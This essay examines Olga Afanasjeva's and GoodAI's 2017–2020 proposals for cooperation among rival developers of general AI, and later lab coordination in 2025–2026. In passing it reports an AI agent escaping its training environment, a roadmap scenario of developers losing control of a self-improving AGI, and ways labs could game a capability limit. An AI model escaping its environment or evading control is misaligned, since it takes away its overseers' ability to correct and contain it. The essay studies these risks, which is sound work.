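# Olga Afanasjeva on cooperation among developers of general AI

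## Who is Olga Afanasjeva, and why did she think an AI race would endanger safety?

Olga Afanasjeva is the chief operating officer of GoodAI, a Prague company that researches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform a broad range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't designed for. In 2017 and 2018 she argued that competition to build AGI first could lead developers to neglect safety, and that they needed reasons to cooperate. She told Velinger (2018), in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*, an interview for Charles University, that she studied Czech and fine arts at the University of West Bohemia and then took a second master's degree, in public and social policy, at Charles University. According to Welcome to the Jungle's company profile, *GoodAI*, she has worked at GoodAI since its early days and designs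 fashion in her spare time.

She also directed the General AI Challenge, GoodAI's series of prize competitions. In its second round, "Solving the AI Race", GoodAI asked the public in 2018 for ways to reduce the risks of such a race. According to GoodAI's *HLAI Conference*, she headed the Human-Level AI conference for the company that August, which drew more than 500 people to Prague and included a panel on the AI race.

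Marek Rosa, a video-game developer, founded GoodAI in 2014 with $10 million of his own money. GoodAI's *Team, partners and supporters* gives the company's mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. In December 2016 Rosa and his staff launched the AI Roadmap Institute, which, according to GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute*, compares research groups' plans for reaching general AI and explores how to keep humanity safe once it arrives. GoodAI uses "roadmap" to mean a diagram of possible futures that shows actors, decisions and outcomes. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the Precipice*, called the institute independent. This overstates its independence, since GoodAI lists a team drawn largely from its own staff, including Rosa and Afanasjeva, with outside researchers as collaborators and advisers. According to GoodAI,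 in May 2017 the institute held its first workshop on avoiding an AI race and also had a talk in Berlin on how to get to general AI fast.

### What she signed, and with whom

Few of the available sources are Afanasjeva's work alone. Her one solo text on the race is a column for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, which printed her name as Afanasieva. The column is undated, but she invited readers to enter the 2018 prize round, so it dates from the first half of that year. There are also two interviews and the slides from a talk, which *Solving the AI Race* cites as Afanasjeva (2018).

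She co-signed three longer texts. *Avoiding the Precipice* is a report on the workshop in Prague in May 2017 and has six signatories, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, all of GoodAI, reported on a second workshop, held in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. Rosa (2017) posted that report on his blog in December. The third, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, is a white paper with ten authors. It came out of a 2018 meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies. Afanasjeva joined the meeting remotely.

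GoodAI published other material without a byline, notably *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018). It is evidence of the company's thinking and only indirectly of Afanasjeva's.

### From competition to neglected safety

Rosa and colleagues described an AI race as a competition to be first to develop and deploy "sufficiently transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society drastically. An AGI would qualify, and very strong specialised systems might too.

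Afanasjeva and colleagues expected the abilities of the first AGI to grow exponentially, so that other developers would struggle to catch up. In such a winner-takes-all race, every developer has a reason to deploy early. Safety work is lengthy and tedious, and the signatories feared that developers would stop prioritizing it once the race was on. They also passed on a concern that a race could give the key players an incentive to break agreements with one another, and Rosa and colleagues repeated this concern after the Tokyo workshop.

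Afanasjeva thought that teaching, training and especially testing a general AI might be far more tedious than developing its base algorithm. If so, the first team to finish the algorithm would still have most of the wait ahead of it while its rivals caught up, and would be under pressure to cut testing short. She did not spell out this reasoning, and mentioned hasty deployment under competitive pressure only in a parenthesis. GoodAI's unsigned roadmap describes the full sequence, using an imaginary company called C1. C1 creates an AGI while others are still racing. Its people grow anxious, deploy the system before they have assured its safety, and lose control of it. If the AGI then improves itself too fast for its developers, humanity loses its say over the future. If it improves more slowly, C1 and others may have time to form a safety consortium and regain control of the system.

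Rosa and colleagues had two harms in mind: an accident, and a select few keeping the benefits of AGI. The second could happen even if no one skipped a test, because the owner of a perfectly safe AGI could win the race outright and choose not to share. Rosa and colleagues also held that a race could develop whatever the competitors' intentions. Their first example was an actor trying to build transformative AI as fast as possible to help humanity, which is almost word for word GoodAI's own mission.

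Duettmann and colleagues also warned that a race could raise the risk of war before anyone had an AGI. The closer one actor gets to AGI, the stronger the incentive for its adversaries to stop it, perhaps at any cost, and the leader would find it hard to prove that its system was safe or its goals benign. They also suggested that an AGI race might be harder to manage than the nuclear and space races. The prospect of killing millions deters a nuclear attack, whereas developers expect to profit from AI. Satellites can watch enrichment plants and rocket sites, but an inspector would struggle to tell dangerous AI work from beneficial work. The paper has ten authors, so it is impossible to say how much of this is Afanasjeva's.

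### Whose values win

In her column, Afanasjeva gave more room to a different worry, which was how a general AI would acquire its values. She wrote that narrow AI, which is built for a limited set of tasks, takes its values from people rather than developing its own, as when a system acquires a racial bias from human-generated data. A general AI would have to learn values, and she gave two reasons for not writing them into the code. The first was that people who understand the principles behind their culture's rules can act consistently in situations the rules don't cover. The second was that values ought to evolve, since nobody now would want to live by the values of the centuries that accepted slavery, and an AI might discover better values than ours. GoodAI therefore planned to teach its systems gradually, much as families and schools teach children, through increasingly difficult lessons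 in virtual environments, and to keep them out of the real world until they were ready.

Afanasjeva argued that whoever creates general AI would directly influence its values, and that the technology would also give its owner such a competitive advantage that these values "would ultimately dominate our universe". On this view, a race could end badly even if the winner's system had passed every test.

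The conclusion is slightly at odds with her reasons for teaching. If an AI can outgrow its teachers' values, as she hoped, then the winner's values need not dominate for long. She seems to have believed that early lessons set the direction of all later learning, which may be right, but she did not argue for it. She also assumed that cultures share some good values that a general AI could spread. A few months earlier she had put her name to a more cautious view, when Rosa and colleagues noted that people disagree even about human rights and privacy, and that this disagreement needed attention before anyone tried to align AI with a set of values.

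### From avoiding the race to guiding it

In the Prague report, Afanasjeva and colleagues called the first mover's advantage decisive and urged AI developers to avoid the race altogether. They concentrated on the period before AGI exists because they wanted to prevent problems rather than fix them later. GoodAI dates the report to September 2017 in one place and November in another, both before the Tokyo report came out.

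Fourteen people attended the Tokyo workshop, among them the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and researchers from Cambridge, the University of Tokyo and Peking University. The report that followed is noticeably calmer. Rosa and colleagues thought ordinary progress in narrow AI unlikely to set off a winner-takes-all race. Their working assumption for 2017 was that companies were competing for steadily better narrow AI, and for talent. A widely recognised race to an AGI that improves itself was "possibly 15 years" away. (This is a guess at when the race would begin, and says nothing about when anyone would finish it.)

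They also described two ways a race to AGI might go. In one, a single actor is years ahead of everyone else and holds a monopoly. Their precedent was Britain, which had 40 million people and by 1900 had used its technological lead to build an empire with about a quarter of the Earth's land and population. In the other, several actors advance side by side, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the early years of space exploration. Much would depend on the kind of AI. A single system that brought swift and dramatic change would favour the monopolist, while an AGI assembled from many specialised parts could leave each stakeholder in control of its own part.

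The Tokyo report even includes some praise of competition, on the grounds that it helps people focus and lifts up the best solutions, whereas too much compromise can produce something nobody wanted. These remarks come from notes of a discussion and may be any participant's opinion, but the conclusion is the signatories' own. They wrote that they were proposing to "guide, manage or mitigate the pitfalls" rather than avoid the race, and that the prize round, until then called "AI Race Avoidance", would probably need a new title.

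Afanasjeva is the only person who signed both reports, so the change may be partly due to her having different co-authors. But she kept to the later position when she spoke for herself. Her slides set the goal of mitigating the risks of the race, and in the column she wanted to mitigate a winner-takes-all outcome. In keeping with the older aim, Duettmann and colleagues still looked for ways to avoid races before they start or, failing that, to influence how developers create and handle an AGI. The opposition to a winner-takes-all outcome did not change, and Rosa and colleagues wrote that it has to be okay to come second.

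### What the argument takes for granted

The argument depends mostly on its first step, for which Afanasjeva and colleagues gave one reason, the expected exponential growth. They offered no evidence that growth would take this form. Rosa and colleagues reopened the question in the Tokyo report, where they listed linear or diminishing returns from self-improvement as the assumption and an "intelligence explosion" as the counter-assumption. They also allowed that a limit on the resources that support intelligence might prevent an overwhelming winner. Yet they assumed that a winner-takes-all race would come at some point, which is hard to reconcile with diminishing returns.

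Afanasjeva and colleagues cited a mathematical model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which gives some support to the claim that hurry leads developers to neglect safety. They gave no example of a developer that had cut testing to beat a rival. But they also wrote that any sensible developer would want to keep its AI from harming its creator and humanity, and that even a malicious one would presumably not want to harm itself. If so, hurry alone does not explain the neglect. Perhaps the developer misjudges the danger, or fears a rival's victory more than an accident. Rosa and colleagues allowed for misjudgement when they wrote that developers may "ignore or underestimate" safety procedures, but they did not explain why competition would make anyone underestimate them.

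The remaining steps of the argument are less developed. Rosa and colleagues gave no example of a broken agreement, and they left entrants to the prize round to work out how to make a winner honour earlier promises. Whether a few people keep the benefits depends on the winner's character. In GoodAI's roadmap, C1 with a monopoly may share the benefits of AGI and create an economy of abundance, or keep them and leave society very unequal.

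This limits what the argument can establish but doesn't refute it. Rosa and colleagues described mitigating a race as basically an insurance, which is probably the fairest way to read the whole case. A homeowner has reason to buy insurance even if a fire is unlikely, because a fire would be ruinous and nobody can rule one out.

### Timing and safety in the interviews

In interviews, Afanasjeva also spoke about when AGI might arrive and how to make it safe. In Radio Prague's 2017 *Future of robotics and artificial intelligence debated at Prague conference*, she called the arrival of AGI "difficult to estimate". The rest of the conversation was about jobs, education, business uses and the trend towards AI methods that improve other AI methods.

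By August 2018 she was more hopeful. She told Velinger that she saw no physical barrier to AGI and that someone might yet find an algorithm that moved research significantly ahead. Midway through the Prague conference, she said, more than 40 percent of those answering an online survey expected AGI within five to ten years. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) gives a slightly lower final figure, with 37 percent expecting human-level AI within ten years. Attendees of a conference on human-level AI are not a neutral sample.

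She told Velinger that developers should keep unfinished systems in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, just as nobody would let a self-driving car onto the street without many hours on a closed track. She also saw a use for emergency shutdown buttons, but thought it more important to teach the AI human values and make the design safe from the outset. For example, a robot sent to fetch something from another room should not break through the wall to get it.

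All of this advice is for a single developer with a single system. Neither interviewer asked about rivals, and Afanasjeva did not bring them up, even though the conference she had just helped run had a panel on the AI race. She also did not connect her optimism about timing with the race, although an early AGI would leave less time for testing and for building trust.

Two years later, in *What kind of AGI do we want?*, Afanasjeva (2020) again held that AI systems absorb their designers' preferences. This time she wanted designers to pass on curiosity and creativity, and she doubted that people would want an AGI that always led to the most controllable, "the safest", solution. She did not mention competition between developers, and her last known statements on that subject are from 2018.

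## How did she want to build trust and shared incentives among rivals?

Afanasjeva made her proposals for cooperation piecemeal and never published a finished plan. The most practical proposals come from the Prague workshop of May 2017. She and colleagues wanted rivals to begin with "low-stake" cooperation, meaning joint work in which nobody gives up a competitive advantage, and to use the resulting trust to reach harder agreements later.

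### Starting with little at stake

Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested, for example, that companies could develop talent together and that safety researchers could work with industry. Their reasoning, mostly implicit, was that a company risks little by running a course with a competitor, since it loses only the course if the competitor behaves badly. If the competitor behaves well, the company has learned something about it and can risk a bit more next time. They also expected closer ties between safety experts and company leaders to carry information upwards, as far as the regulators. They thought safety research with working prototypes would achieve more than theoretical argument alone.

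Talent is an odd example, because a company that trains people jointly with a rival may be training the rival's next hires. In the same report the signatories wrote that "extreme competition" was already affecting where researchers worked, and in the Tokyo report Rosa and colleagues assumed that talent would be the key limit on AGI development. Joint safety research is a better example, because a company loses little if a competitor's product is also safe.

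The step from small agreements to large ones is harder to defend. Companies keep small agreements partly because they expect to deal with each other again. In a winner-takes-all race, the winner might never need its partners again, so that reason would disappear just when the others were relying on it. Even after years of joint courses, rivals would know little about what a company would do with an AGI. Afanasjeva and colleagues did not discuss this, though they warned that some intuitive forms of cooperation might make AI development less safe.

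### Working together without agreeing on dates

People who expect AGI soon and people who expect it in centuries have little reason to plan together. Afanasjeva and colleagues asked what roadmap one would draw given a 25 percent chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75 percent chance that it would take between 15 and 400 years. They also worried that if someone announces that AGI is close and it fails to arrive, developers, safety researchers and investors will trust one another less. These groups may also stop believing that AGI could come soon, and so underestimate the risk of a rogue actor deploying an unsafe system.

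They proposed working on safety problems that developers already face and that will also matter for AGI, such as interpretability (understanding how a system arrives at its outputs) and avoiding bias. A company that expects AGI in ten years can therefore work on these problems with one that doesn't expect it at all.

This is probably the strongest of the Prague proposals, since no one has to accept anyone else's forecast to take part. But it may not cover enough. Companies will most readily share work on faults that embarrass them in front of customers, and fixing a biased loan program may do nothing to restrain a system that improves itself.

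### A helpline and an open door

Afanasjeva and colleagues also proposed a kind of "AI safety helpline" that would let anyone use safety research for free without revealing who they were or what they were building. Developers could then use it without fear of losing their competitive edge. It would at least offer help to developers who work in secret, whom most schemes for cooperation miss.

Anonymity would limit the helpline's usefulness, however, because an adviser who knows nothing about a system can offer only general advice and can't check whether the caller followed it. The caller's rivals learn nothing either, so the helpline might make a secret project safer but couldn't create trust between competitors. It would also do little about the main danger of racing, which is that a developer who knows the safe course may be in too much of a hurry to take it.

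Afanasjeva and colleagues wanted alliances to stay open to developers willing to come forward and to admit them gradually. A newcomer would start with matters of little commercial importance, which would ease the burden on everyone and give trust time to grow. Openness should keep an alliance from becoming another team in the race, but it could also let in a member who takes what the others share and gives little back. Gradual admission guards against this only if someone judges when a member has earned the next step, and the signatories did not say who would.

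Developers also need a reason to join an alliance. Duettmann and colleagues pointed out that the International Space Station attracts partners because joint projects can often outspend anyone outside them. They thought it unlikely but possible that even a small group could gather the resources to build an AGI, and such a group would have less reason to join.

### Trust, second place and the veil of ignorance

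The Prague signatories did not define trust. In the Tokyo report, Rosa and colleagues treated it largely as a matter of predictability. They said that actors who are open about their values, transparent about their goals and methods, and consistent in what they do are more likely to form lasting alliances. Rosa and colleagues compared this with trust in machines, since people would trust an AI system if its decisions were transparent and predictable.

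Predictability is useful in practice because outsiders can check whether a company did what it announced, but not whether its intentions are good. Yet a company that openly plans to deploy first and keep the profits is also predictable, and others wouldn't want to depend on it. Openness might also be dangerous for whoever is ahead. Rosa and colleagues asked how to stop the first developers of AGI from becoming a target, and imagined a well-meaning creator making a show of force to fend off nationalization. A leading developer with such worries has a reason to become less transparent as it gets closer to AGI.

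Part of their answer was to make second place acceptable by leaving room for more than one actor to survive and use AI. They appealed to self-interest. Even a team that expects to win may come second, so it too gains if second place is acceptable. A team that can accept losing also has less reason to skip a test to win.

Rosa and colleagues suggested a thought experiment for the same purpose, the "veil of ignorance", which the philosopher John Rawls made famous. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. In the Tokyo version, everyone involved in developing transformative AI assumes that somebody else will create it first, or that they will have no part in it. The report's signatories expected this to lead them to write rules that benefit all of humanity.

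People choosing rules in the Tokyo exercise must assume that they have lost, whereas Rawls's choosers don't know whether they will be lucky. This should produce more cautious rules, but a developer who is years ahead will struggle to take the assumption seriously. The exercise should work best while nobody can tell who is ahead, which is a reason to settle the rules early. It can't restrain a company that abandons the assumption once it is winning.

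### What each party would gain

In June 2018 GoodAI held a workshop in Berlin with the Aspen Institute Germany and the Estonian embassy. Attendees included Afanasjeva and people from Microsoft and the German armed forces' planning office. GoodAI's *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018), which has no byline, groups the incentives to cooperate by type of actor.

Individuals might cooperate to gain control over AI that affects them, and could sign up to a digital "bill of rights" setting out what they would receive in return. Businesses and states would want to share the wealth and knowledge that transformative AI could generate, and neither would want to fall behind. GoodAI expected incentives to change with the technology. While AI is narrow, access to larger markets will probably attract participants. As AI becomes more transformative, they would gain access to a wide range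 of resources, including money.

Fear of falling behind is an awkward incentive to rely on because it is also a common reason for racing. A state that fears being left behind may join a shared project or rush to build its own. Its choice will depend on whether it trusts its partners to share, so the incentive requires some of the trust it is meant to create. GoodAI wrote that individuals might gain "(a feeling of) control". That wording is a little worrying, since a feeling of control wouldn't make anyone safer.

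Duettmann and colleagues wrote that ordinary economic incentives might look small beside the advantages of an AGI, and that a wish to benefit humankind might not motivate everyone. Someone who wants long-term profit needs a different reason to cooperate from someone who wants intellectual progress. They therefore called for a full map of the actors' motives and included a sample map by GoodAI.

In the column she signed as Afanasieva, she made the more ambitious suggestion that the parties develop the next generation of AI together. They could then share its benefits, make a winner-takes-all outcome less likely and do more work on safety and on teaching AI values. Co-development addresses the winner's temptation directly, because the partners would win together. It also involves high stakes, since each partner would have to share the research that gives it an advantage. She knew the idea was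 incomplete and asked readers how it would work in practice and whether there was a better way.

Afanasjeva and colleagues acknowledged that someone still had to find an incentive robust enough to push even unknown actors towards beneficial AI, or at least towards AI that people can control. Rosa and colleagues repeated the point and asked what would keep a member in an alliance and how to guarantee safety if some actors refused to cooperate. An alliance can't put pressure on a developer nobody has heard of. Afanasjeva and her co-authors also had no way to bind a winner, because a share in the benefits can't tempt a developer that already has them all.

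### Company C1 and "United AI"

In its September 2018 roadmap, GoodAI tried to work out where cooperation would make a difference. It presented three scenarios from the position of an imaginary company, C1, intended as vivid examples rather than a complete list.

In the scenario where C1 hurries and loses control of its AGI, cooperation comes only after the accident, and only if the AGI improves itself slowly enough to leave time for it. The AGI disrupts the economy, which drives the groups it harms to join the safety consortium with C1. GoodAI expected this alliance to last because it formed out of necessity.

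The next scenario begins with developers who see AGI mainly as a source of economic and social power. They do a lot of safety work but keep most of their research private, and their alliances are mostly public relations. The outcome then depends largely on how much they cooperate. A few companies might work together on "low stake" safety issues to build trust, and this might grow into "United AI", an imagined counterpart to the United Nations whose members would collaborate on algorithms and safety. GoodAI thought this path more likely to lead to a powerful and safe AGI, because talent from around the world could contribute to safety features and testing.

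If trust fails, the same developers work in secret. Several AGIs may then appear at about the same time, which could lead to a war between their owners or a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. Alternatively, C1 may gain a monopoly. In one of the stranger scenarios, C1 has no interest in this world and leaves unnoticed to explore the universe.

In the remaining scenario, narrow AI develops smoothly into AGI. Companies form a consortium for the safety of narrow AI, where those that later build AGI can first learn to trust one another. GoodAI noted that actors who pursue only AGI might be left out. A company founded to build general AI could easily be one of them, but GoodAI did not say how to bring them in.

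"United AI" is the best possible outcome of the low-stakes idea. GoodAI described a small safety project and a global organisation but did not explain the difficult step between them, which was why companies that had shared the project would give up their secrets to the organisation. It concluded that finding the right incentives at each point in time remained one of the biggest challenges.

### The Foresight version

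Duettmann and colleagues also thought rivals should first work together on specific problems where less is at stake, which would set an example and leave them with working arrangements they could use for harder ones. They suggested shared frameworks, curricula and benchmarks, which would give the key actors a common basis for negotiation. This approach is more robust than the Prague version, since a benchmark that everyone accepts remains useful even if its users distrust each other. The group also had some evidence that the field was already fairly cooperative. In a 2017 survey, the risk researcher Seth Baum identified 45 projects aiming at AGI, many of which shared collaborators or staff.

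The recommendation appears in an unsigned chapter, and Duettmann signed the executive summary, so it can't be firmly credited to Afanasjeva. She may well have contributed to the chapter, though, because it includes GoodAI's roadmap and model of incentives, and its definition of an AGI race is close to the one in the Tokyo report.

### What rival labs did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies and direct competitors, have since cooperated in a way that tests the low-stakes idea, though there is no sign that either drew on Afanasjeva's work. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings that August. This is close to what the Prague signatories had in mind. The models were already in public use, so each company revealed little by letting a rival test them.

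The subject became more sensitive in 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, although Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be difficult. On 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

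Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its training environment. As Constantin pointed out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The Tokyo signatories had left much the same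 questions unanswered nine years earlier.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures in return and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on perplexity, and noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarised two problems that Anthropic raised: labs would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment challenges, and they could use the time to find better ways of training models. To show how much reinforcement learning can matter, he compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which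 had about the same perplexity but capability scores of 127 and 149. Labs that agreed to limit one measure might therefore still compete on another.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought such a limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals for slowing development. They also thought developers could game it, for instance by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored badly on ordinary text.

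So far, events fit the idea of starting with low-stakes cooperation fairly well. The two companies first tested released models, then published figures that labs rarely share, and are now discussing limits. They also started with a common measure, much as Duettmann and colleagues recommended. But Pachocki gave urgency as his reason for publishing, and the companies might have taken the same steps out of alarm alone, without any earlier trust.

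The companies made their biggest sacrifices alone. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. If trust depends on predictability, a rival may learn more from such a delay than from years of joint work on small matters, because it can see what the company does when restraint requires a sacrifice.

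On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a "rare joint statement", as Ma (2026) described it in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. The companies disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Both companies also moved up their plans to switch their own systems to safer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

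Although the subject is serious, the stakes of cooperating were low in Afanasjeva's sense, because Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on a secure internet and neither would gain an obvious advantage by publishing an attack. The companies did not say they had shared their methods with each other, so their statement is weak evidence of trust between them. They also noted that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and neither their statement nor the proposed limits would bind a developer who did not join.

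## What part did she give to governments, the public and prizes?

Governments can compel a developer who refuses to join an alliance, but Afanasjeva and her co-authors were wary of asking them to. In the Tokyo report, Rosa and colleagues expected any discussion of the race to involve the military and big companies, "not because we necessarily want them to shape the future" but because they are key stakeholders. One of the report's open questions was how to stop governments and armies from seizing an AGI for their exclusive use.

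### Why regulation might backfire

Rosa and colleagues worried mainly that governments would regulate too strictly. If developers find the rules unacceptable, they wrote, some may ignore them and risk the penalties. They compared this with a total ban on alcohol or gambling, which may lead people to continue illegally, while well-designed rules can reduce the worst effects, such as addiction. They didn't spell out how the example applies to AI, but presumably a developer in hiding would be more dangerous than one in the open, because nobody could inspect its work or help make it safe.

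The comparison with Prohibition is stronger the more easily developers can hide. Rosa and colleagues' working assumption was that AGI would take a large, well-funded project with a lot of infrastructure, which is much harder to hide than an illegal still. Their counter-assumption was that a small group with a few key insights might be enough, in which case a ban could well fail as Prohibition did.

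They were also cautious for a stranger reason. They suggested that regulation can be seen as an attempt to limit future actors who will be more intelligent or more powerful, so the rules should benefit everyone if we want to avoid conflict. It isn't clear whether they meant AI systems or the people who own them, but in either case rules matter most when they restrain actors who don't want to obey them.

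This doesn't show that Afanasjeva opposed regulation. The Tokyo signatories wanted to compare it with self-regulation and structured incentives, and the prohibition example comes from an appendix of questions. In its report on the 2018 Berlin workshop, GoodAI wanted governments to protect citizens from losing out to automation, and mentioned a "Global AI Fund" that might pay for a basic income in developing countries. However, strict rules would have constrained her employer.

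### Would voluntary rules hold?

In the Foresight white paper, Duettmann and colleagues addressed the objection that voluntary cooperation may collapse without enforcement. They described how researchers and companies could set soft safety norms before states act. Others would at first ostracise anyone who broke a norm, and official enforcement would come later. But they thought this was unlikely to be enough for AGI. People usually follow social norms when little is at stake, and it is unclear what they would do when the stakes are high and there is no chance to learn from mistakes.

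The white paper also discusses a proposal by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy for a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" under the United Nations, with a global task force to monitor research and enforce safety guidelines. Duettmann and colleagues repeated an earlier warning that an international council's resolutions have little force unless members have reasons to obey them. Inspectors could monitor hardware fairly easily, but they could not monitor many of the limits one might want to place on software. The group also doubted that Western governments could lead, since large institutions move slowly and committees have a poor record with long-term plans. Norms are probably too weak and governments probably too slow, and Afanasjeva proposed no solution to this in her own name.

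### Open debate without "fearmongering"

She and her co-authors were much more enthusiastic about involving the public. Rosa and colleagues thought that openness builds trust because everyone can learn about the subject and nobody hides anything. They wanted people from all disciplines to take part, since AI is relevant to everyone alive, and they counted future generations as stakeholders. They added that keeping quiet about a race won't achieve anything if it is already under way. In the Prague report, Afanasjeva and colleagues had asked for help from psychologists, behavioural economists, game theorists and security experts, among others. They also hoped that transparency would make excessive regulation and "unreasonable political control" less likely.

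The Tokyo signatories believed that people were, for the moment, a greater risk than AI, and that fearmongering in the media could only damage constructive dialogue. They accepted that fear of an immediate threat gets people to act, but thought a positive approach may motivate people better in the long term. They appealed to behavioural psychology to support the long-term claim, but named no study.

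This is a little awkward coming from Afanasjeva, who had signed *Avoiding the Precipice*, a report that compared the first general AI to Pandora's box and warned of developers "sacrificing safety of humankind and their own". GoodAI's Berlin report suggests that the two can be reconciled, because doomsday scenarios are useful for planning as long as nobody presents them as the only possible outcome. The distinction is reasonable, although GoodAI itself noted that newspapers like doomsday because it makes a good story.

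Playing down the danger may also make coordination harder. A later model by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will favour faster development until coordination is based on common knowledge of the global risks. If so, developers need to know about the danger and know that their rivals know about it.

GoodAI wants both to reassure people and to include them, and these aims sometimes conflict. The Berlin report calls for education and public campaigns that focus on "making people accept change". But people who join an open debate must be free to decide that the change is a bad idea.

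### How the prize worked

GoodAI first used prizes to speed up work on general AI. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the company proposed a competition with a prize of millions of dollars for an AI agent that learns gradually, reusing old skills to acquire new ones. The first round of its General AI Challenge, in 2017, was on gradual learning and drew more than 500 registrants. According to GoodAI's *Round results*, the jury selected no winner and split the second prize of $7,000 among four finalists. GoodAI later used the same series of competitions to look for ways of managing the race to build general AI.

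"Solving the AI Race", which ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018, was the first round that required no programming. In her slides, Afanasjeva said its primary objective was to find one or more solutions for mitigating the risks of the race. The secondary objectives were to understand the race better, raise awareness of it and collect ideas that were as diverse as possible. People could enter policy proposals, analytical frameworks, roadmaps or better ways of approaching the whole problem, with a summary of up to two pages. The prizes totaled $15,000, or 0.3 percent of the $5 million GoodAI had announced for the Challenge.

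GoodAI received 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions. It passed a shortlist of anonymised entries to five judges:

- Danit Gal of Keio University, who had attended the Tokyo workshop
- Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville
- Virginia Dignum of TU Delft
- Marek Rosa of GoodAI
- Rodolfo Rosini of the investment firm Zeroth.ai

The judges gave each entry from 0 to 3 points for impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty. "Acceptance" meant how likely the people involved in AI were to adopt the idea, and "integrity" meant how ethical it was, including whether it put anyone at a disadvantage. The judges then discussed their scores and chose six winners.

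The final version was simpler than the plan Afanasjeva and colleagues had announced in 2017. Under that plan, an expert jury would reward the idea that showed most promise for safe development, and industry leaders would then assess the ten best entries, plus a few of their own choice, for a separate business prize. In the final version, five judges, two of them from business, estimated whether companies would accept an idea. The original plan would have asked more of the companies themselves. Their answers might have been the competition's most useful result, since the hardest part of any agreement is getting rivals to join it.

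### The winning entries

GoodAI's results page lists David Klimek twice, as a $3,000 winner and as a $2,000 runner-up. The first entry should name David Denkenberger. Its biography is of a mechanical engineer in Alaska, and University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Denkenberger Wins Top Prize in AI Challenge* makes clear that this is him. Klimek appears only once in the list that Worley (2018) posted as *Solving the AI Race Finalists*. The amounts also fit, since three prizes of $3,000 and three of $2,000 make $15,000, whereas a fourth top prize would make $18,000.

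One of the top prizes went to Ehrik Aldana, who studied political science at Yale. In *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, Aldana (2018) imagined two states, most likely the United States and China, deciding whether to keep to an agreement that sets and enforces safety standards. A state "defects" if it develops AI outside the agreement. The game they are playing depends on how each state ranks the four possible outcomes.

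| Game | A state's preferences, best outcome first |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defect alone, both cooperate, both defect, cooperate alone |
| Chicken | defect alone, both cooperate, cooperate alone, both defect |
| Deadlock | defect alone, both defect, both cooperate, cooperate alone |
| Stag Hunt | both cooperate, defect alone, both defect, cooperate alone |

Aldana calculated the payoffs from what each state believes. If both cooperate, a state's payoff is the chance of a beneficial AI times its value times the state's share of the benefits, minus the chance of a harmful AI times the harm. In the Stag Hunt example, a beneficial AI is worth 7 and a harmful one does 17 in harm. The agreement has a 90 percent chance of producing a beneficial AI, and one state would receive 30 percent of the benefits. Its payoff from cooperation is 0.9 × 7 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 17, or 0.19. That is barely positive,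 but much better than its payoff of −10.1 if both states defect.

Aldana wrote that cooperation is the dominant strategy in a Stag Hunt, the best choice whatever the other state does. This is true of the numbers in the example but not of the game in the table, where a state that expects its rival to defect does better by defecting too. Each side in a real Stag Hunt cooperates only if it trusts the other, so Afanasjeva's trust-building would help most in that game. Trust is not enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Aldana concluded that cooperation there would be vulnerable without effective enforcement.

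Aldana also suggested persuading the public or the elite of AI's catastrophic risks as one way to change the game, since states are more likely to be in a Stag Hunt if they think the harm from AI far outweighs the benefit. The judges gave the entry a top prize, though this advice is hard to reconcile with GoodAI's preference for positive stories.

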